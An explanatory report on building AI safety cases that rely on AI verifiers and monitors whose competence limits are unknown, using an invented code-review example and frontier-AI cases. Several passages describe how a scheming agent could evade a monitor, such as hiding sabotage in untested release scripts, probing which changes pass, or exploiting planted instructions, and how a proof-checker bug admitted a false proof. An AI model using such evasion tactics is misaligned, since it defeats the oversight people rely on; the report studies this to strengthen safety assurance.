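# Can a safety case rest on AI verification whose competence bounds are unknown?

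## What a safety case is, and what an AI verifier does in one

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The system's developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to deploy the system, and a regulator or another evaluator then judges whether the argument is sound. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment for decades. Since 2024, researchers and developers have begun to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and many of these cases depend on a second AI that checks the first.

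That second system is an AI verifier, meaning an AI system whose verdict on another system's outputs or actions the safety case relies on. The system it judges is the checked system, and a verifier that watches the checked system while it runs is a monitor. Verifiers make mistakes, and a safety case can allow for them if their rate is known. It is harder to do so when nobody has established which kinds of output or action the verifier judges reliably, which is common. Anyone who writes or signs a safety case then has to decide whether it can rest on such a verifier.

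### From reactors to frontier AI

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a move from rules to goals. The regulator sets the goal and the operator has to show how its design meets it, which suits industries where technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Safety cases later spread to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, to the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash, and to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

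Safety cases are less well proven than their wide use suggests. A review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, not because there is conclusive evidence that they work.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) did the most to bring safety cases to frontier AI. The second paper distinguishes a safety case, which concerns one system, from a developer's safety framework, which is a policy for the whole company. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and both Anthropic and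 Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks.

Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case in older industries begins with the design and continues until decommissioning, whereas AI safety cases mostly argue, at deployment, that testing found no problem. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because the test planes didn't crash. Some of this difference may be hard to avoid. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, and often evaluate it without any fixed standard of right answers. An AI safety case therefore relies more on tests than a case for a jet engine would, and much of that reliance is on a verifier's test results.

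### The running example

This report uses one invented example throughout, and all its numbers are made up. An AI agent submits 10,000 changes a quarter to a company's software. An AI verifier reads each change and either passes or blocks it. Human reviewers have time to examine 500. A few of the changes are harmful, meaning they open a security hole or switch off a safeguard, either by mistake or because the agent is pursuing something its developers never intended.

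### Claims, argument, evidence, and the doubts that undo them

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the agent's code changes pose no unacceptable risk to customers". It can include a numerical threshold, and Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period of deployment. Evidence is the data that supports the claim. In the running example, it might be the result of a test in which engineers planted 200 harmful changes and the verifier blocked 180. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the data to the claim. Safety case writers usually divide the top claim into smaller claims, and keep dividing until evidence directly supports each one.

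Many steps in the argument depend on a side-claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate this with an invented claim that a company could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three sub-claims cover the three activities, but their times add up to seven days only if there is no delay between activities. For the code verifier, the matching side-claim is that the 200 planted changes resemble the harmful changes the agent would really submit. The argument depends heavily on this side-claim, and a careless author could easily leave it out.

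A defeater is a specific doubt which, if true, would undo a claim or the evidence for it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give a simple case: the claim that a drone can fly safely in current wind conditions fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. Barrett and colleagues distinguish defeaters by the part of the case they attack:

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim directly. Attackers break into a customer's account through a change that the verifier passed.
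- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The engineers mislabelled some of the 200 planted changes, so the figure of 180 is wrong.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The figure of 180 is right, but the planted changes were crude and the agent's would be subtle.

Doubts about where a verifier is competent are mostly of the undercutting kind, where everyone may accept the test result and still disagree about what it shows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar gap in Google DeepMind's argument that its model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims while hiding them from its overseers. The main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the supporting reasoning covered only harm through scheming in one internal setting. The reviewers recommended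 narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other routes to harm.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for a method of building safety cases, makes a systematic search for defeaters one of its main requirements. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fragment of a case about cyber misuse and tried to quantify the remaining doubt. All seven components of the fragment had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). By the same arithmetic, if we are only 90% confident in the verifier, we can't be more than 90% confident in the conclusion, however strong the rest of the case is. Barrett and colleagues caution that this applies to arguments in which every part must hold, and that several diverse arguments for the same claim might give more confidence.

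### Where the verifier enters the argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for AI safety into four kinds, and an AI verifier can turn up in any of them.

An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if nobody monitored it. A red team, a group of people playing the attacker, works out how the system might do harm and designs proxy tasks that the system would have to master before it could do that harm. The developers then train the system on those tasks and show that it still fails. If a model scores the attempts, that model is a verifier. If it marks successes as failures, the system will look safer than it is.

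In a control argument, the system may well be capable of harm, but the restrictions around it prevent it from causing any. Monitoring is one such restriction, so the running example falls under this type of argument. Clymer and colleagues conservatively assume that the system pursues its best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, so a red team has to look for that strategy and show that it fails against the safeguards.

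In a trustworthiness argument, the claim is that the system could do serious damage but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. The evidence is how it behaves across a wide variety of circumstances. If a model judges that behaviour from records, any bad behaviour it fails to recognise will be counted as evidence that the system is trustworthy.

A deference argument rests on the verifier's verdict: AI advisors judge that another system is safe, and the safety case includes the claim that these advisors are at least as reliable as human decision-makers. Barrett and colleagues have taken a modest step in this direction by using a panel of language models, in place of human experts, to estimate probabilities for individual parts of a safety case.

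Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these kinds of argument roughly in this order as systems grow more powerful. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives a reason. Inability and control arguments both require the system's capabilities to stay below some threshold, and a control argument also requires the red team's attacks to be at least as good as any the system would devise. That becomes hard to defend once the system rivals human experts. If this is right, safety cases will rely more on AI judgement as people become less able to check it.

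### The verifiers in use

Monitors that read what an agent does are probably the most familiar kind. Some see only its actions and outputs. Others also read its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Developers also combine monitors in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with probes on the model's activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

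Other verifiers judge finished work. Graders mark answers in tests or during training. Code reviewers read proposed changes, as in the running example. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists code review by agents among the company's layers of defence.

A proof checker also judges finished work, but it is an ordinary program, not an AI. It tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic and offers a kind of assurance that no language model does.

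### Measuring a verifier

Two error rates describe how a verifier performs. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases it passes. Researchers often report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks or flags. Suppose 100 of the quarter's 10,000 code changes are harmful, and the changes fall into two groups: changes to ordinary application code, and changes to the scripts that assemble the software and ship it to customers.

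| Kind of change | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, passed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, passed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | 76 | 4 | 162 | 8,838 | 5% | 1.8% |
| Release scripts | 14 | 6 | 36 | 864 | 30% | 4% |
| All changes | 90 | 10 | 198 | 9,702 | 10% | 2% |

Overall accuracy would be a poor guide. The verifier gives the right verdict on 9,792 of 10,000 changes, nearly 98%, but a verifier that passed every change would be right on 99%.

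The competence region is the set of cases in which the verifier's miss rate is at or below the rate the safety case needs. If the case needs 10%, application code lies inside the region and release scripts lie outside it. The combined miss rate of 10% meets the requirement even though the rate for release scripts does not. A miss rate is defined only for a group of cases, so the region's boundaries depend on how finely someone divides the cases. In practice, nobody at the company would have this table, because filling it in requires the right verdict on all 10,000 changes, and anyone who had those verdicts would not need the verifier.

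### How much anyone knows about the limits

A proof checker's limits are known by construction. Its designers can tell from its rules alone that a pass means the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. They also know in advance that a bug in the checker could break that guarantee, and that a pass doesn't show that the theorem captures what people cared about.

For most AI verifiers, the best available knowledge of their competence is an estimate from tests. Someone runs the verifier on cases whose right answers are known and counts the errors. The estimate is subject to chance, and strictly it applies only to the kinds of case and the exact version of the verifier that were tested.

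Where no such test applies, the verifier's limits are unknown, and nobody has grounds for saying whether it does well or badly. The same verifier can have well-measured limits on application code and unknown limits on release scripts. Known limits can also become unknown without anyone at the company changing the verifier. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications run on another firm's model, which that firm can update without notice.

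These unknowns matter more now because AI monitors are in common use. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that companies, third parties and governments already use them in training, evaluation and deployment. Developers often build them from their own internal models, and monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, describe them as the main oversight of agents running inside the companies. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that one frontier agent typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Those limits may also be changing, since Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill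 and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening.

People cannot simply take over the checking. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents, it had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). According to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, the team used AI to read them, spent roughly $400,000 doing so, and was left with doubts about whether the AI's account was true.

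The code reviewers in the running example face a smaller version of the same problem. After examining the 288 blocked changes, they have time to check 212 of the 9,712 that the verifier passed. If they pick the 212 at random, they have about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one of the ten harmful changes that got through.

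## Stating exactly what the case claims about the verifier

A first draft of the safety case for the code agent might say "the AI reviewer will catch harmful changes". Nobody could refute this claim, because if a harmful change reached customers, the author could reply that the reviewer catches most of them, that this one was unusual, or that someone had updated the reviewer since. A test result or an incident can count against the claim only if the author commits to numbers and conditions beforehand.

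Safety case authors often lack those numbers and may be tempted to describe a procedure instead. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, found this in the New York court system's rules and guidance on legal AI. Lawyers have to understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations", and the official documents call for error rates and lists of tools to avoid. That evidence does not exist, so the courts and bar associations prescribe training, checklists and human review. The court system also approves tools for its own staff, but approval means only that a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular legal task. A safety case can go wrong in the same way if it states that every change passes through an AI reviewer that the security team has approved, because this could be true even if the reviewer misses half the harmful changes.

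### A claim that evidence could refute

For the running example, a better version would be:

> During the first quarter of 2027, the verifier will pass at most 1% of the harmful changes the code agent submits and block at most 2% of the harmless ones. A harmful change is one that opens a security hole or switches off a safeguard. Both the verifier and the agent run in their configurations of 1 January. The claim holds even if the agent has read the verifier's instructions and spreads the harm over several changes.

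The definition of harm has to be precise enough for two engineers to label the same change the same way. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, separates a requirement, which is usually in ordinary language, from its approved formalization, the version people have agreed to check against. A checker can apply the formalization correctly and still let through something that violates the requirement. Here the requirement is that no change endangers customers, and the formalization is that no change "opens a security hole or switches off a safeguard". One engineer might count a change that copies customer data into a log file as harmful under that definition, while another might not.

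The author also has to state what kind of agent the verifier faces, because the miss rate depends on it. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated the attacks. A developer could truthfully quote either figure without mentioning how the attacks were generated.

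The miss rate is easy to confuse with the share of passed changes that are safe, which can make the verifier look better. In the earlier table, the verifier passed 9,712 changes, of which 10 were harmful. An author could truthfully write that 99.9% of the changes it passes are safe, although it misses one in ten harmful changes.

The claim should include the false-alarm rate, because a verifier could catch every harmful change simply by blocking all changes. At a 2% rate, the verifier blocks about 200 harmless changes a quarter, and a person has to look at each one. The rate can't go above 5%, because the verifier then blocks about 500, which is all the reviewers have time to examine.

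### The RobotCorp case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through these choices for an invented company, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that share a workspace with people, for instance in car factories, and its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write product code. The paper starts from Google DeepMind's argument that the model was unable to scheme, which outside reviewers had criticised. That argument assumed, among other things, that a company's existing oversight works as well against an AI as against human employees.

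The team withdrew the assumption because it contained no quantity, and no measurement could count for or against it. As Barrett and colleagues put it, "An argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case". The team replaced the assumption with a detection rate, E, which is the proportion of planted adversarial changes that the company's checks prevent or detect before the code is merged into the product, at a false-alarm rate the developers can accept.

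E applies against an adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. It can read the codebase, its history and the whole review process, and it can spread one exploit over any number of changes. It cannot write to the systems that run the checks, or to the record that traces each change to an approved requirement.

E also applies to only one configuration of the agent: a model version, the software around the model and a set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can only propose code changes, not merge them, until the team has revalidated the checks. Barrett and colleagues point out that two standards, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and UL 4600 for autonomous products, impose the same kind of duty when a company modifies a system. Where the check is itself an AI, the author should hold the verifier's configuration constant too, since a new version of the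 verifier could change E even if the agent stays the same.

Barrett and colleagues think this change cancels four older objections, including that the agent may write better code than any reviewer and that it produces more code than reviewers can read. They reason that these are objections to the idea that a human reviewer can beat the agent, which is not part of the new case. The new case relies on checking every change with tools that have different blind spots, running those checks where the agent cannot reach them, and analysing the agent's changes together as a history. "Cancels" seems too strong. An agent that codes better than its reviewers will probably still get more past them, which will lower E. The gain is that this problem would now show up in a measurement.

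The top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. The team divides the allowance as follows:

- 1 in 20,000 for harm that involves human malice
- 1 in 40,000 for harm from the agent's mistakes
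- 1 in 40,000 for harm from the agent's scheming

These figures add up to 1 in 10,000, provided every harmful scenario falls under exactly one heading. The team has a rule for assigning mixed scenarios but has not yet tested it. A scheming agent could do harm through the product code or by acting directly on the company's own systems, for example by diverting money to pay for computing. The team has also not set shares for these two routes, yet the product-code branch already uses the full 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the other. Barrett and colleagues list the lack of any derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure as an open doubt.

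E has no value yet either. The team intends to derive it from the scheming allowance, and a rough calculation suggests how demanding it could be. Suppose, pessimistically, that the agent makes one attempt at sabotage that would cause unacceptable harm if nothing stopped it. Suppose also that the robot's physical limits, which do not depend on its software, fail to contain one such attempt in 100 (an invented figure). If the two layers fail independently, then

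(1 − E) × 1/100 ≤ 1/40,000, so 1 − E ≤ 0.25%.

The checks would have to catch 99.75% of such attempts. Without any credit for the physical limits, they would have to catch 99.9975%.

All eight items of evidence for the code checks are marked "to be gathered". One will come from planting exploits spread over two to five changes, and another from a trial comparing reviewers who see the agent's explanation of a change with reviewers who don't. Because the evidence was missing, the team changed the decision that the case supports, so RobotCorp's head of product development now decides only whether to pay for building the controls and gathering the evidence, and leaves deployment for later. This is a sensible use of an unfinished case, as long as nobody later treats the case as complete.

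### Working out the miss rate the case needs

The company in the running example can derive its number more simply. Suppose it will tolerate an average of 0.1 harmful changes getting through each quarter, or one every two and a half years. If the agent submits N harmful changes a quarter and the verifier's miss rate is m, then N × m get through on average, so the case needs

m ≤ 0.1 / N.

If there are at most 10 harmful changes a quarter, the verifier can miss at most 1% of them. If there are 100, as in the earlier table, it can miss at most 0.1%. The verifier in that table missed 10%, so it let through 10 harmful changes, 100 times the tolerated number.

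The result depends as much on N as on the tolerated number, so N needs its own evidence. N can't be worked out from the verifier's record without knowing its miss rate. If the verifier correctly blocks nine harmful changes in a quarter, N is 10 at a miss rate of 10% and 18 at a miss rate of 50%. People could examine a random sample instead, but the 500 changes they could review if they spent all their time on this would be too few. If 58 of the 10,000 changes were harmful, a sample of 500 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. To support "at most 10" with 95% confidence, the reviewers would have to find nothing harmful in roughly 2,400 changes, and they would have to recognise every harmful change they saw.

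Past counts are also a poor guide to deliberate harm. An agent's mistakes may come at a fairly steady rate, but a scheming agent could submit nothing harmful for a year and then ten harmful changes in a day. The company might gain more from suspending the agent at the first confirmed sabotage, as RobotCorp plans to do. If each attempt has an independent chance m of getting through, then on average at most m/(1 − m) attempts succeed before the verifier catches one, no matter how many the agent would have made. A miss rate of 9% would keep that average just below 0.1, and 9% is much easier to achieve than 1%. But this result depends heavily on the attempts being independent, and an agent that has found one blind spot can use it repeatedly. The company would also have to confirm the sabotage and suspend the agent before its next change went through.

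### How aviation and car makers qualify a checking tool

Other industries have long had to decide when a tool may replace a check. In aviation, the standard for qualifying software tools is DO-330, which developers use alongside DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, explains that developers must qualify any tool they use to meet a DO-178C objective if they don't verify its output. Qualifying a tool means showing, before anyone relies on it, that it is fit for its stated use. Even at the lowest grade of qualification, the user must write down what the tool has to do and show that it does so in the setting where it will run.

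The qualification grade depends on how critical the software is and, as AdaCore notes, on how a tool error could affect it. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing v2.0* gives the full scheme. Failure of level A software could be catastrophic, while failure of level D software would have minor effects. The grades run from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5, the least.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
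|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, where its results justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work dropped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An AI verifier that only replaces human code review would fall in the bottom row. If the company also cited the verifier's passes as a reason to skip security testing, the verifier would move up one row. If it repaired code as well as judging it, it would move to the top row, where the demands are much greater. An author who follows this scheme therefore has to list every other check the company has dropped or reduced because of the verifier.

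The scheme also covers tools used to build or verify other tools. For a tool graded TQL-1 to TQL-4, the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS) advises that developers must also qualify any such tool whose output nobody verifies. Similarly, if another AI has tested and scored an AI verifier, that other AI may need to be qualified too.

ISO 26262, the car standard, gives more weight to whether other checks would catch the error. The user asks whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one. If so, the user judges how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or reveal the malfunction. A tool whose errors would almost certainly be caught needs no qualification. Otherwise, the tool must be qualified, using methods that depend partly on how dangerous a failure of the car part would be. These methods include validating the tool, assessing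 how its maker developed it, and drawing on past experience with it. In the running example, people recheck only about 2% of the changes that the verifier passes, so the verifier would probably fall into the strictest class.

Neither standard was designed for language models. DO-330 sets fairly light requirements for tools that can only miss errors. This is reasonable when engineers write the code in good faith and other checks remain in place, but less so when the verifier is the main check and the agent writing the code may be looking for whatever it misses.

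### Supporting claims and their evidence

A miss rate covers only the changes that reach the verifier. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI developers and test a broader set of claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds the whole evaluation around verifying or falsifying what the developer says about safety. monika_j and Hobbhahn apply this to monitoring and propose six claims, which begin with these three:

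- Coverage: monitors run in every setting where the developer deploys AI internally.
- Capability: monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, meaning an AI running inside the company outside its developers' control.
- Trust: the monitors are trusted.

The proposal focuses on whether the developer would notice an agent subverting a monitor and would disclose the incident appropriately. It leaves aside containment, such as sandboxes and blocking actions.

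Coverage directly affects the arithmetic above. Suppose 5% of the agent's harmful changes bypass the verifier and reach the product. If the agent makes 10 harmful changes a quarter, then even with a perfect verifier an average of 0.5 would reach the product, five times what the company tolerates.

The capability claim needs a number before it is much use in a safety case. As worded, the claim is absolute, so a single missed case would refute it, and no real monitor is likely to meet that standard. It also needs a stated adversary and configuration, as E has. "Trusted" needs a definition too. For the code verifier, it might mean that the verifier would not pass a change it had identified as harmful. Whether the verifier can be trusted in that sense is a pressing question if the company built it on the same model as the agent.

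These claims call for different sorts of support. Tan distinguishes four kinds of evidence for an assurance obligation, which is a condition that has to hold for a guarantee to apply. In the running example they might look like this:

- Proof is a mathematical demonstration. Engineers might prove that the merging software never accepts a change without a pass from the verifier.
- Data comes from measurement and carries statistical uncertainty. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate need this kind of evidence, and hundreds of test cases would be necessary to support even the 1% figure.
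- An organisational decision is a recorded choice by someone with the authority to make it. Examples are the tolerated average of 0.1 and the rule that nobody changes the verifier's configuration during the quarter.
- Engineering judgement supports an assumption through review, testing or experience, without proving it. The assumption that the planted changes resemble the agent's real ones belongs here.

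Labelling the evidence in this way makes it harder to pass off a judgement as data. Tan also limits statistical guarantees to a recurring population of cases and a fixed version of the system that produces them, and requires recalibration after a material change in either. An agent's everyday mistakes could form such a population, but a single, carefully timed act of sabotage could not. A measured miss rate would therefore support the claim about sabotage only with a good deal of engineering judgement added.

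Under Tan's framework, AI takes part in a piece of work only when every obligation has adequate evidence of a suitable kind. Until then, the existing process continues without AI. Tan was similarly strict about results in a trial on the design of an aircraft wing spar. An AI-generated design program passed all 23 of its automatic checks and went forward. The calculated stresses were later favourable too, but the evidence that the calculation was fine-grained enough did not meet a standard set in advance, so Tan referred the stress criteria to engineering judgement instead of recording a pass. Under the framework's rule, RobotCorp's agent would have to stay out of the product code until the team had set a target for E and gathered evidence that its checks meet it.

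## Deciding whether the case needs to know the verifier's limits

Suppose the company in the running example tests a new version of its verifier and finds that the verifier misses at most 0.5% of harmful changes in application code. Nobody has tested it on release scripts. The safety case needs a miss rate of at most 1% over all harmful changes. Whether the test supports that depends on what share of harmful changes are in release scripts.

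### What an untested region does to the miss rate

Let m be the highest miss rate that the tests allow inside the tested region (a later section covers how to estimate it). The outside share, u, is the share of harmful cases that fall outside that region. The remaining 1 − u fall inside it, and the verifier misses at most m of those. It might miss every case outside, since nobody has evidence to the contrary. Adding the two parts gives

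overall miss rate ≤ (1 − u)m + u.

To keep this at or below a target t, the author needs

u ≤ (t − m) / (1 − m).

With m = 0.5% and t = 1%, u can be at most about 0.5%, or one harmful change in 200. The table below assumes that the agent submits 10 harmful changes a quarter and that the company will tolerate an average of 0.1 of them getting through.

| Outside share (u) | Highest possible miss rate | Harmful changes passed per quarter, at most |
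|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 0.55 |
| 20% | 20.4% | 2.04 |
| Unknown | 100% | 10 |

More work on application code would barely help, because u could be no more than 1% even if the verifier missed nothing there. A more favorable assumption about release scripts wouldn't help much either. If the author could show that the verifier misses at most half of the harmful changes outside the tested region, the limit on u would rise from about 0.5% to about 1%, but the company lacks the evidence from outside the region needed to show this.

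The last row uses 100% because the test result gives no basis for any particular lower figure. It is not a prediction, since a verifier that does well on application code probably catches many harmful release scripts too.

The author has to measure u on harmful cases, not on ordinary traffic. In the table from the first section, release scripts made up 9.2% of all changes (920 of 10,000) but 20% of the harmful ones (20 of 100), so an author who counted all changes would put u at less than half its true value. This mistake is easy to make because anyone can count release scripts, but the harmful ones have to be found first. The harmful changes that the verifier has already blocked are a biased sample, because it missed a larger share of the harmful release scripts than of the other harmful changes. Of the 90 it blocked, 14 were release scripts, which would put u at about 16% instead of 20%.

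Even an accurate count of past harm is little use if the checked system can choose where to act. A scheming agent that knew the company had tested the verifier only on application code could put all its sabotage into release scripts, making u equal to 1. An outsider could do the same by planting instructions in a document the agent reads. Neither would need to know the verifier's exact limits, since either could submit small, excusable changes of various kinds and see which ones get through. Permissions are a better basis for limiting u than past behaviour, because an agent that can't edit release scripts can't hide anything in them.

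### The argument against relying on unknown limits

The inequality leads to a general argument, with four premises:

1. The safety case holds only if the verifier's overall miss rate is at or below some target.
2. The test evidence limits the miss rate only for the kinds of case on which someone has tested the verifier.
3. Nobody has shown that few harmful cases fall outside those kinds.
4. Nothing else in the case limits the miss rate there.

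It follows that the evidence is compatible with a miss rate far above the target, so the case does not support its conclusion.

The author decides whether the case depends on the miss rate, and may be able to design the system so that it doesn't. The claim about test evidence is harder to avoid. Test results often apply to similar cases, but the author then has to support the claim of similarity. The company can investigate whether few harmful cases fall outside the verifier's limits, and this is where more work is most likely to save the safety case.

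The last premise is where AI verifiers differ from ordinary software. Engineers who understand why a conventional program works can reason about inputs they never tried. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that developers arrive at the behaviour of a machine-learning system by experiment, and that its inner workings are too opaque for that kind of reasoning.

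The argument seems sound to me wherever all four premises hold. It is an undercutting defeater, so it weakens the support for the safety claim but does not show that the system is dangerous.

### Four replies

A year without an incident is some evidence that the verifier is reliable, but less than it appears to be. If the company tolerates an average of 0.1 harmful changes a quarter, a verifier that let through three times as many would still have about a 30% chance of a clean year (e^−1.2 ≈ 0.30). The record also includes only the misses that somebody noticed. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb, a system that has run for n hours without failure, and about which nothing else is known, has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failure.

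They add that prior confidence can make a failure-free record much stronger evidence. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system contains no relevant faults, n hours without failure can support a prediction of roughly 10n more. But that confidence comes from understanding the design, so engineers may not be able to claim it for an AI component. The reply therefore shows that the verifier can handle the kinds of harm that have come up so far, provided people would have noticed its failures. It doesn't show how well the verifier would handle other kinds of change, or an agent that starts behaving differently.

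A second reply, which is fair, is that nobody has mapped the limits of human reviewers either. People also fail when conditions change in ways they haven't noticed, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe an example. In 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400, and the cabin filled with smoke. On the earlier 737s that the pilots knew, smoke in the cabin pointed to the right engine, so they shut it down, even though it was working and several instruments correctly showed that the left engine was faulty. The left engine then failed and 47 people died.

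The comparison shows that if the company accepted human review without measuring its miss rate, it can't consistently object to the verifier because its miss rate is unmeasured. Showing that the verifier is as good as the people it replaces would still require testing both on the same changes. An agent that finds a weakness in the verifier can also exploit it repeatedly, because the same verifier reads all 10,000 changes. Human reviewers have different weaknesses, and the agent can't be sure which of them will read a change.

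A third reply points to the other barriers, such as security tests, a sandbox and a staged release. If those barriers would keep the risk acceptable even with the verifier switched off, the reply succeeds, and the case doesn't need the verifier. More often the author wants to multiply the verifier's miss rate by the failure rates of the other barriers. That needs a number for the verifier, which is what is missing, and it needs the failures to be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication naive. They see no feasible way to validate independence, and they note that some situations are simply hard, so every component may fail on them together. The reply establishes that a miss need not lead to harm, but leaves unproved how often it would. (The arithmetic of combined barriers comes later.)

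The last reply is that the verifier only has to lower the risk. This is a convincing reason to install one. Nuclear plants work this way. An operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in to keep it within safe bounds, and an assured shutdown system backs up both. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the first two systems don't provide the guarantee, but they reduce how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown.

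However, a safety case usually makes an absolute claim about risk, and "lower" is only a comparison. A verifier could halve a risk that was 20 times too high and leave it 10 times too high. It could even raise the risk if the company drops other checks in response or reviewers stop reading carefully. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the well-documented tendency of people to either ignore automation or trust it completely. False alarms also take up reviewers' time. An author who relies on this reply can claim that the verifier adds protection if everything else stays in place, but needs other evidence that the total protection is enough.

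None of these replies removes the need to know the verifier's limits when the safety case relies on its miss rate. But in at least four arrangements, the case doesn't rely on the miss rate, or relies on much less.

### A proof that a small program can check

The company could require the verifier to supply a proof with every pass. The proof could be written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. An AI can find the proof by any method, and Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, then checks it. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) uses this approach for a large body of AI-written mathematics in which no human reviews any proof. The reviewer has to trust the kernel but not the model, and only has to confirm that the kernel accepted the proof and that the statement is the intended one.

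A verifier that is bad at finding proofs will often fail to find one, and the company will then block harmless changes or send them to people. But as long as the kernel is sound, the verifier can't pass a change that violates the proved statement. Its unknown limits therefore cause false alarms, which the company can see and count, rather than misses it can't detect.

How far a user can rely on the checker depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts from malicious ones, and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For honest attempts, the check marks beside a theorem in the editor are enough. For high-risk cases, the reference recommends writing the statement in a separate trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel and confirms that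 it proves that exact statement. The user still has to trust the logic, the kernel's code, comparator, the sandbox and whoever wrote the statement.

One of those failed in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, that exploited a missing check in the kernel. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, even through comparator. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, but only because nanoda had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a small reproduction. De Moura concludes that a second checker is still worth having, provided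 both are up to date.

The software around the kernel can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that a flaw in a low-level function for cutting up text caused Lean to display check marks beside a nonsensical proof.

A safety case should allow for these failures, but they are easier to deal with than the limits of an AI verifier. A bug is in a particular place in the code, engineers can repair it, and other people can write a second checker from scratch.

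A harder problem is whether the statement means what people intended. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses that the kernel doesn't check this. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a specification for a sorting program that requires the output to be in increasing order but not to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy that specification.

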